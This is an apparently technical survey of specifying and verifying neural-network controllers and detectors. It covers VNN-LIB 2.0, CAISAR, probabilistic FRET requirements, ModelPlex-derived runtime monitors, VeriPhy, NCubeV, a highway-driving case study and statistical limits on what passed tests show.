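Many verifiers accept properties written in VNN-LIB, the common language of the field's annual competition. A VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample to the property. To verify "if P, then Q", the verifier searches for an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. The property holds if no such input exists.

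Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and tools implemented incompatible variants of it. It could refer to only one network with one input and one output, so it could not express most relations between runs unless someone merged the networks first. It was also very verbose, taking a couple of thousand lines to state robustness around one small image, which takes one line of mathematics.

In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) give the VNN-LIB language a grammar, a type system and a mathematical meaning, and define all three in Agda to check that they are consistent with one another. A query can now declare several networks, such as two copies of the same network to state monotonicity or global robustness, or two networks with the same structure and different weights to check that a compressed network still behaves like the original. It can also refer to values inside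 a network.

The network is stored separately from the query, normally in a file in ONNX, a standard format for exchanging trained networks. Roy and colleagues kept this arrangement so that a verifier can analyse the same file that will run in the product. A query such as "X[0] ≥ 0.5 and Y[0] ≤ 0.1" therefore has no definite meaning without that file, because Y is whatever the network computes from X. ONNX also has no formal semantics. Cordeiro and colleagues found that its documentation explains convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in a single sentence: the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output".

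Roy and colleagues can't repair ONNX, so they separate it from the query language. They list what any network format must define, such as its number types and the function that a model computes, and call this list a network theory. The meaning of every VNN-LIB query follows from the network theory for the relevant ONNX version. When ONNX changes, only the theory has to change. The ONNX version comes from the model file, so people who publish a verification result have to record it along with the VNN-LIB version, but they sometimes forget.

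A query can still be mismatched with the model file. When a network has several inputs, VNN-LIB 2.0 matches the query's inputs to the model's by order and checks their types and shapes. If a new export swaps two inputs of the same type and shape, such as two camera images, the query remains valid but constrains the wrong quantities.

Version 2.0 also addresses the difference between real numbers and machine arithmetic. Many verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although it will run with rounding errors. Cordeiro and colleagues cite researchers who found inputs for which a "verified" network violates its property when run. A specification writer who accepts this risk must now declare the values as "real". Otherwise, the verifier must follow the model's own number types.

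Several teams behind leading verifiers have committed to supporting the new version. This should make properties easier to exchange, but it doesn't make them easier to prove.

### Moving part of a specification into the network

CAISAR offers another way around the limits of a query language. It extends Why3, the verification platform that SPARK and Frama-C also use, with operations for loading and applying networks. Alberti and colleagues noticed that verifiers often accept calculations inside a network that they don't accept in a specification. CAISAR therefore moves such calculations from the specification into the network as extra steps.

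The specification for ACAS Xu includes converting feet and feet per second into normalised inputs, and converting the output back to its original scale. The threshold of 1,500 in the first property corresponds to about 3.99 in the network's units. CAISAR builds a larger network that takes inputs in their original units, performs both conversions and returns a score that the verifier can compare directly with 1,500. It can also join two networks, so that a property about how the second responds to the first becomes a property of a single network.

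Networks with the conversions inside them were larger and harder to verify. Alberti and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu properties in two forms, first with normalised inputs and then with the conversions inside the network. The verifier PyRAT proved six properties in the first form but only two in the second, and ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, settled all ten in the first form and seven in the second, and crashed on the other three. With the larger networks, the Python version of Marabou reported counterexamples to three properties that should have none, so an engineer using only that tool would have looked for faults in a correct network.

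CAISAR can also express the requirement that two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.125 on every permitted input. Every verifier its developers tried on this requirement timed out.

CAISAR's editing of networks also conflicts with the aim of VNN-LIB 2.0. Roy and colleagues object to merging networks before verification because the verified file is then no longer the deployed one. The same objection applies to CAISAR's edited networks unless the product runs the edited file too. If it doesn't, the proof also depends on CAISAR having added the extra steps correctly.

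### Requirements over human concepts

None of these languages can define a pedestrian, and *Fighting AI with AI* proposes using a vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, to recognise such concepts. Its example is a NASA rover that must eventually reach a traffic cone once it is on its path. The temporal formula needs only two basic statements, "on path" and "cone encounter". For each camera image, the vision-language model CLIP calculates how similar the image is to a caption for each statement. If the similarity is above 0.4, the monitor treats the statement as true. It then evaluates the formula like any other temporal monitor, and in the demonstration its verdict is "true" from the third image onward.

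An engineer can read this requirement and connect it to the rover's purpose, which they could not do with a formula over pixels. However, "cone" here means any image that CLIP scores above 0.4. If CLIP mistakes an orange jacket for a cone, the monitor reports success while the rover is somewhere else. Fog might cause errors in both CLIP and the rover's own vision, and the monitor would then be least reliable in the conditions where it is needed most.

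Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu present the method as a research idea and give no error rates. They also note that such models still struggle with complex spatial relationships. Even if the error rates were low, the requirement would suit tests and monitors much better than proofs, because a verifier trying to prove it for every execution would have to reason about all the images that CLIP might accept as a cone.

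### Requirements with probabilities

"Always detect pedestrians" would be unrealistic even with a perfect definition, because learned detectors miss some. A more realistic requirement limits how often this happens. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, extend NASA's FRET for this purpose. FRET's restricted English now has a field for a probability. One requirement concerns a system that detects runway incursions, meaning aircraft or vehicles on a runway where they shouldn't be. Whenever there is an incursion, the system must detect it within 10 time steps, with a probability above 0.9999. FRET translates this into PCTL*, a temporal logic with probabilities:

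P≥1 [ G ( incursion → P>0.9999 [ F≤10 detected ] ) ]

G and F mean "always" and "eventually", as in STL. The inner part requires the probability of detection within 10 time steps to exceed 0.9999. The outer part requires this to hold, with probability 1, at every moment when there is an incursion.

It makes a large difference whether a probability applies to the whole requirement or only to the response. Suppose there is an incursion in one take-off out of 1,000, and the whole statement "if there is an incursion, the system detects it" must be true with a probability above 0.99. A detector that never detects anything satisfies this requirement, because 99.9% of take-offs have no incursion. Mavridou and colleagues therefore put the probability after the condition, so that it applies only to the response.

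They tested the language on requirements from four sources:

| Source | Requirements | Expressible in FRET |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial requirements from a 2008 survey | 133 | 108 |
| Papers that cite the survey | 199 | 175 |
| Public benchmark for probabilistic verification | 38 | 30 |
| Aircraft taxiing, take-off and landing, from the aerospace company RTX | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 391 | 334 |

The total is about 85%, and it stays about the same without the RTX requirements. Most of the failures came from limits that FRET already had. For example, FRET can't express a limit on the probability that a queue fills up between 0.5 and 2 time units from now, because its time intervals must start at 0. The 85% applies only to requirements that PCTL* can express, since the researchers excluded those that need another logic.

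A requirement written in FRET can still produce a formula with the wrong meaning. The researchers generated more than 7,000 small random models, calculated separately whether each should satisfy a formula, and compared the results with those of a model checker. This exposed a mistake in their translation, which had dropped a requirement whenever a mode of operation never ended. Confirming that the RTX formulas matched the engineers' intentions took about 30 hours of discussion. That seems a reasonable amount of time for an aircraft, but requirements written in restricted English still need careful review.

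A probabilistic requirement also needs a source for its probabilities. RTX checked its formulas against a probabilistic model of the system, so the result depends on how accurate the model's figures for sensor and network errors are. One missed incursion doesn't violate the requirement, and a monitor must observe many incursions to establish much about a rate of 0.9999. If nearly all incursions happen in daylight, a detector can also have an excellent average rate while missing every incursion at night.

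### Contracts that allow "unknown"

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that a detector should be able to return "unknown" when its images are unclear, so that it doesn't have to guess. They focus on the boundary between a neural component, such as a vision network, and the ordinary software that reasons about its output. If only a label such as "pedestrian" crosses this boundary, the planning software has to treat the label as a fact.

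One proposal is a contract that covers much more than the output format. The contract states the conditions in which the network should work, such as sensor quality, weather and maximum delay. Each output comes with an estimate of its uncertainty, the place and time for which it is valid, and its provenance (the evidence behind it). If the conditions are not met, the uncertainty grows too large or the observations contradict one another, the component must return "unknown" or report that it is working in a degraded state.

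For example, a vision network might report a pedestrian 12 m ahead, give or take 1 m, valid for the next 0.2 seconds. The planning software can then have its own exact contract, which requires it to brake if a pedestrian could be within the stopping distance or if the network's answer is "unknown". Engineers can prove that the software meets this contract without defining a pedestrian in pixels. The vision network still has to report ranges that contain the real pedestrian sufficiently often. Zheng and colleagues point to statistical methods for deriving such ranges.

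The contract also has to limit how often the network may answer "unknown", because a network that always gave that answer would meet every other requirement and the car would never move. The contract can't prevent confident mistakes. If the network wrongly reports an empty road with low uncertainty, the planning software gets no signal to brake. Zheng and colleagues accept that these contracts guarantee nothing by themselves. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no experiment measuring how well such an interface works.

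### Are these the right properties?

One objection to much of this work is that researchers choose properties because they can write them down. Alberti and colleagues explain the field's focus on local robustness in much the same way. They point out that functional specifications for images and text are often impractical, whereas local robustness still applies and is well defined. But passengers in a self-driving car want it to notice pedestrians, and a proof that its vision network is robust around 10,000 photographs gives them little reason to believe that it will. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, add that guarantees for neural networks often rely on simplified assumptions or heavy computation.

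Robustness is useful for finding faults, even though a proof of robustness is not evidence that the network detects what it should. If an imperceptible change to a photograph changes the network's output from "pedestrian" to "empty road", the network has a fault under any definition of a pedestrian.

The developers of CAISAR and VNN-LIB 2.0 hope that richer languages will lead to better properties, since nobody can verify a requirement that the tools can't express. They are probably right, but every verifier ran out of time on the comparison of two networks, which suggests that the language isn't the only bottleneck.

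Zheng and colleagues accept much of the objection. They would focus on properties that engineers can state precisely and that have an identifiable effect on the safety of the whole system. The crosswind controller's requirement meets both conditions, but a vision network's robustness to small changes in a photograph meets only the first unless someone shows what the rest of the system needs from it. This reply is convincing for controllers with a few physical inputs. For vision networks, it moves the formal requirement to the surrounding software, and engineers still need labelled images to find out whether the network detects pedestrians.

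## How does a safety proof about a physical model become a monitor for a learned controller?

In the crosswind example, engineers worked out a sufficient condition for the network by hand and then proved that meeting this condition keeps the car on the road. For systems that move continuously, a method called ModelPlex can derive such a condition mechanically from a safety proof. Engineers can use the condition to override a network's commands or to restrict its choices. They can also give it to a verifier as the property to prove about the network.

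### Hybrid programs

Differential dynamic logic describes a physical system as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary computation with motion along differential equations. The one-dimensional car, whose position p must stay above 0 and whose controller chooses a velocity v at least every T seconds, needs two short programs:

```
ctrl:   v := *;  ?(p + Tv > 0);  t := 0
plant:  { p' = v, t' = 1 & t ≤ T }
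```

In ctrl, "v := *" gives v an arbitrary value. The question mark introduces a test, which ends any run that fails it, so only velocities inside the control envelope remain. The last step resets a clock. In plant, the position changes at rate v and the clock advances at rate 1, and the motion must stop by the time the clock reaches T.

In the car's safety claim, T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(ctrl; plant)*] p > 0, the square brackets (the "box") mean that p > 0 holds after every run of the program inside them. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run of the program α. KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic, can prove the safety claim with the loop invariant T > 0 ∧ p > 0, using the same induction over control cycles as the proof by hand.

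### Deriving the controller monitor

A neural network doesn't contain the test p + Tv > 0, so the proof applies to a car with a neural controller only if the network's commands stay inside the envelope, which must be checked.

Checking only the car's position would give a warning too late, and so may checking a loop invariant. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) illustrates this with a water tank. A controller adjusts the flow into the tank at least every ε seconds, and the water level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The loop invariant is this same bound on x, so it fails only once the tank has overflowed. The monitor therefore has to check that the flow the controller has just chosen is at most (m − x)/ε. If the tank has room for 3 more litres and the controller may not run again for 5 seconds, the limit is 0.6 litres per second.

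ModelPlex finds such conditions by asking whether the proved controller could have made the same change as the real one. Let p, v and t be the car's values before the real controller runs, and p⁺, v⁺ and t⁺ the values afterwards. The derivation for the car takes five steps:

1. The question is whether some run of ctrl ends with exactly the new values: ⟨v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺).
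2. Since "v := *" can produce any number, there only has to be some v for which the rest succeeds: ∃v ⟨?(p + Tv > 0); t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺).
3. A run passes the test only if the condition is true: ∃v (p + Tv > 0 ∧ ⟨t := 0⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)).
4. After the reset, t is 0: ∃v (p + Tv > 0 ∧ p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺).
5. The only v that can satisfy this is v⁺, which leaves p + Tv⁺ > 0 ∧ p⁺ = p ∧ t⁺ = 0.

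The final formula contains no program and no quantifier, so a computer can evaluate it by inserting five numbers (p, T, v⁺, p⁺ and t⁺). Every step of the derivation applies a rule of the logic, so the derivation also proves that the formula is correct. Deciding whether a formula of real arithmetic is true for all values can take time that grows doubly exponentially, but this work is done before the system runs. At runtime, the computer only evaluates the final formula for given numbers, which takes time proportional to the formula's length.

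Mitsch and Platzer automated the derivation partly because these formulas are easy to get wrong by hand. For example, someone writing a monitor for a whole cycle, including the motion, might copy the condition t = 0 from the program. But the clock has advanced by the end of the cycle, so the monitor would reject correct behaviour.

Their theorem about controller monitors assumes that somebody has proved the loop safe with an invariant, that the invariant holds when the controller runs, and that the controller changes only the variables that ctrl may change. If the monitor's formula is true of the old and new values, ctrl has a run that makes exactly this change, the invariant still holds afterwards, and the motion in the model can continue from the new state. This holds whether the new velocity came from a neural network, a hand-written program or a random number generator.

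The theorem covers only the controller's decision. The model monitor checks whether the real car then moves as plant describes, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends such monitors to quantities that sensors can't observe.

### Overriding commands with VeriPhy

The simplest way to use the formula is to check each of the controller's commands before it reaches the motors, and replace any that fail with a fallback. An older design called Simplex also switches from an untrusted controller to a trusted one. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), ModelPlex adds a monitor derived from the verified model and a proof that the monitor is correct.

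*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool that turns a proved model into a complete program of this kind. The fallback needs its own proof that its command passes the monitor whenever the invariant holds, as the command v = 0 does for the car.

Their main example is a small robot that drives towards an obstacle at distance d, with a maximum speed V and at most ε seconds between decisions. The central part of its monitor is

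(d ≥ εV ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) ∨ v⁺ = 0

The robot may choose any speed up to the maximum if it has room for a whole cycle at full speed, and otherwise it must stop. With V = 25 cm/s and ε = 0.22 s, it needs 5.5 cm. This envelope is stricter than necessary. At a distance of 5 cm, a command to creep forward at 1 cm/s would move the robot only 0.22 cm before its next decision, but the monitor would still reject it. The car's condition p + Tv > 0 uses the chosen velocity instead of the maximum, so it would allow the equivalent manoeuvre. How engineers write the envelope therefore determines how many false alarms the monitor raises, and Prebet and colleagues recommend making envelopes as wide as the proof allows.

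VeriPhy also deals with rounding errors, which could make an ordinary program accept a command that the proved condition rejects. The generated program represents each quantity by a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. If the bounds on the distance are 5.49 and 5.51 cm, the comparison with 5.5 cm returns "unknown", and the program uses the fallback, as it does for "false". A verified compiler then translates the program into machine code. The safety proof therefore extends to the code running on the robot's processor, provided that the sensors and their drivers report correct values and the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory.

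In the experiments, the robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller stayed within the envelope, while another was designed to switch to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over at about 4.6 cm and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. Neither controller was a neural network, but the monitor would work the same way with a neural network because it uses only the values before and after a decision.

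### Restricting the choice with justified speculative control

A hand-written controller usually produces one command, so a monitor that rejects it has no other command to choose from. Many neural networks instead give a probability for each possible action. Suppose a car's network assigns 60% to accelerating, 30% to idling (keeping its speed) and 10% to braking, and only accelerating fails the monitor. VeriPhy would discard the network's decision and brake. Justified speculative control chooses the most probable action that passes, so the car would idle.

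Prebet and colleagues note that this approach, also called shielding, still treats the network as a black box and can work during training as well as in operation. It is less suitable when the network outputs a continuous value, such as a steering angle, because there is no short list of alternatives to check.

### Proving the network with VerSAILLE and NCubeV

Both of these methods correct a network while it runs. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) instead uses the same formula to prove that a network never needs correcting. Its method, VerSAILLE, gives a network verifier the property "if the invariant holds, the network's output satisfies the controller monitor". For the car, this is p > 0 → p + Tv⁺ > 0. If no input violates the property, the network can replace ctrl in the loop and the original safety proof still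 holds, for trips of any length.

The invariant limits the search to states that matter by excluding those in which the car is already inside the wall and those from which no controller could prevent a crash.

VerSAILLE's property is also stronger than the ACAS Xu properties, which don't connect one decision to the next. It too concerns one decision at a time, but each permitted decision leads to a state in which the invariant holds again, so a sequence of permitted decisions can't end in a collision.

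However, many network verifiers can't read the property. A car's braking distance depends on the square of its speed, and standard tools accept only linear conditions in a fixed form. Teuber and colleagues therefore built NCubeV, which uses an ordinary verifier for most of the work:

1. It encloses each nonlinear condition between straight-line approximations and splits the property into queries that the ordinary verifier accepts.
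2. The verifier searches for regions of inputs that may violate the property. Within such a region, the network behaves like a simple linear formula.
3. NCubeV substitutes that linear formula for the network and checks the original, nonlinear condition exactly. This discards any counterexample that exists only because of the approximation.

For example, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop. Between 0 and 20 m/s, the straight line 2v is a safe overestimate of that distance. At 10 m/s the line gives 20 m, but the car stops in 10 m. A network that keeps driving with 15 m of room might look dangerous in step 2, and step 3 would correct this.

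Teuber and colleagues applied NCubeV to networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. There is a separate network for each of eight previous advisories, with 270 neurons in its hidden layers. They considered only cases where the other aircraft was in level flight, and they left out the advisory "clear of conflict". The tool proved two of the networks safe in about 20 minutes each. One of these proofs needed the exact check because the approximation alone would have failed. The other six networks were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 counterexample regions. In one counterexample, the advice changed from climb to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds later.

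A proof of this kind removes the need for a monitor that watches the controller, which is especially valuable when no safe fallback exists. However, verification becomes much harder as networks grow. The 270-neuron network was the largest that Teuber and colleagues had verified, whereas the computation needed to evaluate a monitor doesn't depend on the size of the network.

### The highway study

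Prebet and colleagues applied all three methods to a challenge from the ABZ 2025 conference in which a neural network drives a car on a highway. They proved the model safe whether the car was behind or ahead of another car in the same lane, and then concentrated on networks that control the car behind.

Each car has limited speed and acceleration. The front car may do anything within its limits at any moment, including braking at full strength. The rear car's controller runs at least every T seconds, and the proof relies only on a guaranteed minimum braking power. An action is safe if the rear car could take it until the controller next runs and still stop behind the front car, even if the front car starts braking at full strength now.

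Suppose both cars are 5 m long and drive at 20 m/s, both can accelerate and brake at 5 m/s², and the controller runs once a second. Either car needs 40 m to stop. The distance between the cars' positions that each action requires is:

| Rear car's action for the next second | Distance it needs to stop | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 40 m | more than 5 m |
| Idle | 20 m + 40 m = 60 m | more than 25 m |
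| Accelerate | 22.5 m + 62.5 m = 85 m | more than 50 m |

At 30 m, the monitor allows braking and idling but not accelerating. If no other option is safe, the fallback is to brake.

The network outputs three numbers rather than an acceleration, and surrounding software brakes, idles or accelerates depending on which is largest. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller model with these three outputs and proved that it can do nothing the first one couldn't, so the safety proof carries over. ModelPlex's formula for this controller includes clocks and accelerations that the network never receives. The researchers replaced it with a simpler formula over the network's inputs and outputs, and proved the two equivalent as long as the surrounding software works correctly.

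Prebet and colleagues could not use the networks supplied with the challenge, because "brake" meant different things in the specification and in the simulator, highway-env. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, braking lowered a target speed by 5. If the car was travelling at 10 and its target was 20, braking set the target to 15 and the car sped up. The proof doesn't apply to such a controller, so they trained a new network whose actions matched the specification.

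This network drove well in the simulator's default traffic. In a further test, the front car performed emergency braking and the rear car had only its guaranteed braking power. In 1,000 runs, all starting from states in which the crash was avoidable, the network crashed 996 times. With either VeriPhy's method or justified speculative control, it didn't crash at all. The average reward, the score that the network learns to maximise, rose from 5.44 to 16.47 with either method. The car idled in 6.3% of time steps with justified speculative control, but never with VeriPhy's method.

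Prebet and colleagues describe these crashes as provably avoided, which is true of their model, but the proof doesn't strictly cover the simulated runs. Justified speculative control normally checks actions only while the environment behaves as the model predicts. The simulator deviated from the model so much that this rule would have switched off the protection in most situations, so the researchers checked only that the state was inside the invariant. They also relaxed the invariant's speed limits because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside them. For VeriPhy's method, they used a Python version without the verified compilation. The absence of crashes is therefore an experimental result, consistent with the proof.

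NCubeV returned 14,917 regions in which the first network chose an action outside the envelope. An unsafe action leads to a crash only if the front car then behaves badly enough, so the researchers looked for actual crashes by running simulations from sample states in these regions. They found 538 crashes in the default traffic, all of which the car could have avoided by braking.

Prebet and colleagues trace the network's failures largely to its training. The simulator's front cars follow a model from traffic research and rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond when they did. The simulator always gave the network's own car its full braking power, and it seems to have started its runs from only a small part of the possible states.

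They trained a second network with these problems in mind. In training, 80% of runs began inside the invariant, and at every decision each car had a 15% chance of starting an emergency brake. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to make verification easier, and simplified the task by assuming the car always had full braking power.

| | First network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
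| Crashes in 1,000 runs with a braking front car | 996 | 0 |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes found from these regions, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from these regions, braking front car | 3,593 | 8,713 |

After retraining, the verifier still found 11,059 regions, and thousands of simulations that started in them ended in crashes. The retrained network's 1,000 runs missed states that the verifier found. None of those runs ended in a crash, so an ordinary test would have suggested that the new training had worked.

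The region counts don't show which network was worse, or by how much. Regions differ in size, so a count doesn't measure how much of the input space is unsafe. The two verifications also covered different situations, with two cars for the first network and two to five for the second.

### Is the model wrong, or the simulator?

Prebet and colleagues also simulated emergency braking starting from the second network's counterexamples. The car still crashed in 181 cases in the default traffic and in 40 with a braking front car, which seemed to contradict their proof that braking was safe.

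The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats the speed as constant during each one. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 5 m/s² towards a stationary obstacle 40.5 m away. Its true stopping distance is 40 m. With 10 steps per second, a simulator that uses the speed at the start of each step calculates a stopping distance of 41 m, so the car hits the obstacle. With 100 steps per second, the distance is 40.1 m and the car stops in time. When Prebet and colleagues used finer steps, these "Euler crashes" disappeared, while almost all of the crashes that the network had caused remained.

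In this case the simulator was wrong, because its result depended on a step size that has no physical meaning. The proof and the simulator can both be accurate about the front cars, because the proof allows for the worst a front car could do and the simulator reproduces what drivers usually do. But training only on the usual behaviour left the network unprepared for the worst.

The disagreement about "brake" is harder to settle. Prebet and colleagues ask whether they should have changed the network's actions, as they did, or built another model to match the simulator. They defend their choice by citing the written specification, but acknowledge that such a document may not always exist. This defence is reasonable for a research challenge. A company that wanted to use the original networks would have to build a model that matches the simulator, because a proof about direct braking gives no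 assurance about a controller that adjusts a target speed.

### Testing code and models with the same monitor

The monitor can also serve as a test oracle while the code, or even the model, is still unfinished. Strauss and Mitsch (2023) demonstrate this in *Slow Down, Move Over* with responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of driving rules that Mobileye uses as a basis for its self-driving car. The rules define a safe distance between two cars. At or above this distance, both may accelerate and brake as they like within their limits. Below it, they must make a "proper response", which for a car following another means braking at no less than a specified rate.

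The safe distance is the gap the rear car needs to avoid a collision if it accelerates as hard as possible for the whole reaction time and then brakes at the minimum rate, while the front car brakes as hard as possible from the start. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s and the reaction time is 1 second. The rear car's maximum acceleration is 2 m/s² and its minimum braking rate is 4 m/s², while the front car's maximum braking rate is 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 m during the reaction time, reaches 22 m/s and needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops after 25 m, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m.

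Strauss and Mitsch proved in KeYmaera X that the rules prevent collisions between cars driving in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that the distances are as short as possible, meaning that if the cars start any closer, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. This second result uses the diamond formula because it claims that at least one such run exists. Shortening the distances to reduce the monitor's false alarms would therefore require stronger assumptions about how the cars behave.

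To test the rules, Strauss and Mitsch had to turn the envelope, which may allow any acceleration within a range, into a program that picks one. They proved that a simple controller's choices always stay inside the envelope, then translated the controller into Python with rules that they also proved correct, assuming that Python's numbers behave like real numbers. Every state the Python program can reach is then a state the model can reach, so a safety proof for the model also covers the code, and a collision found by running the code is also a counterexample to the model.

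The ModelPlex monitor serves as the test oracle. In one test, the rear car had a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started the proper response. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when starting the proper response would still have prevented the collision. The alarm also identified which condition the controller had violated, so a developer could trace the violation to a particular path through the model. This is more useful than reporting only the collision, because many earlier decisions could have contributed to it.

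The same test can reveal a fault in a model that nobody has yet proved safe. If the cars collide and the monitor has raised no alarm, the controller did only what the model allowed, so the model must allow unsafe actions. The missing alarm doesn't identify the mistake, so an engineer has to study the sequence of actions that led to the collision.

This reasoning assumes that the simulator moves the cars correctly. In the Euler crashes, too, the car braked as the proved model allowed and still crashed. The proof had already shown that the envelope was not too loose for the model's own laws of motion, so Prebet and colleagues could look for the fault in the simulator.

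Tests remain useful after the proofs are complete because the proofs hold for any reaction time and braking power, and someone still has to choose the values. Strauss and Mitsch simulated two cars driving towards each other with reaction times of 1 and 6 seconds. Both choices were safe, but with the shorter time the cars stopped much closer together, which passengers might not accept.

These demonstrations used hand-picked scenarios, with ordinary programs as controllers, so they don't show how many faults the method would find in practice. Strauss and Mitsch suggest combining the monitors with falsification, which would search automatically for scenarios that a person might not think of.

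## What does a passed or failed property test show about a learned model?

One counterexample refutes a universal property. If a sorting routine returns one unsorted array, a programmer can look for the faulty line. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 photographs also refutes "always detect pedestrians", but nobody expected it to be perfect. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) observe in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that engineers can hope for fault-free conventional safety-critical software, whereas failures of neural networks are so easy to find that a perfect network seems unlikely in any real application.

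Testers can conclude little about a learned model from the existence of a violation. They need to know how often the model fails, how much harm the failures do and whether they cluster on particular inputs. For example, two detectors may each miss 1% of pedestrians, but if one misses almost everyone in a wheelchair, it has a serious fault that its average miss rate doesn't show.

Bensalem and colleagues define the failure rate as the probability that the network gives a wrong answer to a random input, when inputs occur as often as they do in operation:

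failure rate = Σ O(x) · [N(x) ≠ f(x)]

The sum runs over all inputs x. N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) is the right answer and O(x) is the probability of meeting x in operation. The square bracket is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree. A property test usually has no f, so it instead counts the outputs that violate the specification.

The rate depends on O as much as on the network. Suppose a detector fails on 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. It would fail on 0.59% of images in a car that does 10% of its driving at night, and on 2.55% in a taxi that does half its driving at night.

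### What 3,000 passed tests show

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, and lower when p is higher. After 3,000 passes with no failures, a tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1% at 95% confidence. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

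If a model passes all n tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, so showing that the rate is low takes many tests. The runway requirement written in FRET allows less than one missed incursion in 10,000, and showing that a model meets it would take about 30,000 incursions without a miss.

The tests must also be independent. Three thousand consecutive frames from one drive count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests because neighbouring frames are almost identical. If developers retrain a network until it passes a fixed set of 3,000 images, the bound no longer applies because they have fitted the network to those images.

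Even a valid bound applies only to the average failure rate over the distribution that the tester sampled. If 1% of the 3,000 images show night scenes, the tester has seen only 30, and 30 passes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at night.

The bound does not protect against an adversary, who can present the same failing input every time, even if it turns up only once in a billion random tests and so hardly affects the rate. The rarity of such inputs also explains why the retrained highway network could complete 1,000 runs without a crash while a verifier still found thousands of unsafe regions.

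### Turning a property into a target for attacks

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for a change to an input that will change a classifier's answer. Most attacks use the network's derivatives to work out which changes will help, so they can handle large networks. But they only look for violations of robustness. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) showed how to use them on many other properties.

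One of their examples is DroNet, a network that steers a small drone. From a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, it calculates a steering angle and the probability of a collision. The property is that if the collision probability is at most 0.1, the steering angle must be within 5 degrees of straight ahead. Their tool, DNNF, converts it in three steps:

1. It negates the property and splits the result into cases. A violation is a collision probability of at most 0.1 together with an angle of more than 5 degrees to the left, or the same probability with more than 5 degrees to the right.
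2. For each case, it adds a layer in front of the network that converts inputs between 0 and 1 into the permitted range.
3. It adds two layers after the network. These calculate how far the output is from meeting each condition of the case, counting 0 for a condition already met, and add up the results. If the sum is 0, the enlarged network answers "violation", and otherwise "no violation".

Suppose DroNet returns a collision probability of 0.3 and an angle of 2 degrees to the right. For the right-hand case, the sum is 0.2 + 3 = 3.2. An attack then tries to change the enlarged network's output by altering the image until the sum reaches 0. Shriver and colleagues proved that the original property holds exactly when none of the enlarged networks can output "violation".

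The sum resembles a robustness value, but every unmet condition adds to it, whereas a robustness value usually depends on just one. The sum has the same problem with units, since 3 degrees counts 15 times as much as a probability of 0.2 in this example.

Shriver and colleagues compared five attacks and a random fuzzing tool with four verifiers, allowing an hour for each attempt. For each group, the table gives the number of properties for which at least one tool found a violation.

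| Task | Properties | Attacks and fuzzing | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a car (DAVE) | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| Recognising digits | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Steering a drone (DroNet) | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The verifiers did best on the small ACAS Xu networks, where one of them was often faster than the attacks, though the attacks found three violations that the verifiers missed. The verifiers couldn't process DroNet's structure. On the steering task, they found 33 violations, all in a network of 10,277 neurons, and none in a larger one of 82,669. The attacks took a median of 20.2 seconds per violation on the smaller network and 20.7 on the larger.

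An attack that finds no violations is weak evidence that a property holds. DeepFool, one of the five attacks, found 44 violations in the smaller steering network and none in the larger, possibly because the researchers left its settings at their defaults. A violation may not matter much in practice either. The DroNet properties apply to every image of 200 by 200 pixels, and most such images look like static. A violation on an image like that refutes the property but doesn't show that the drone would ever steer badly in flight.

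### What verifiers add

Verifiers have improved considerably since 2021. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that include small vision transformers and an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, supports the kind of structure that the earlier verifiers could not handle in DroNet. Attacks have also become part of verification. NNV, which came fifth, first searches for a counterexample and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

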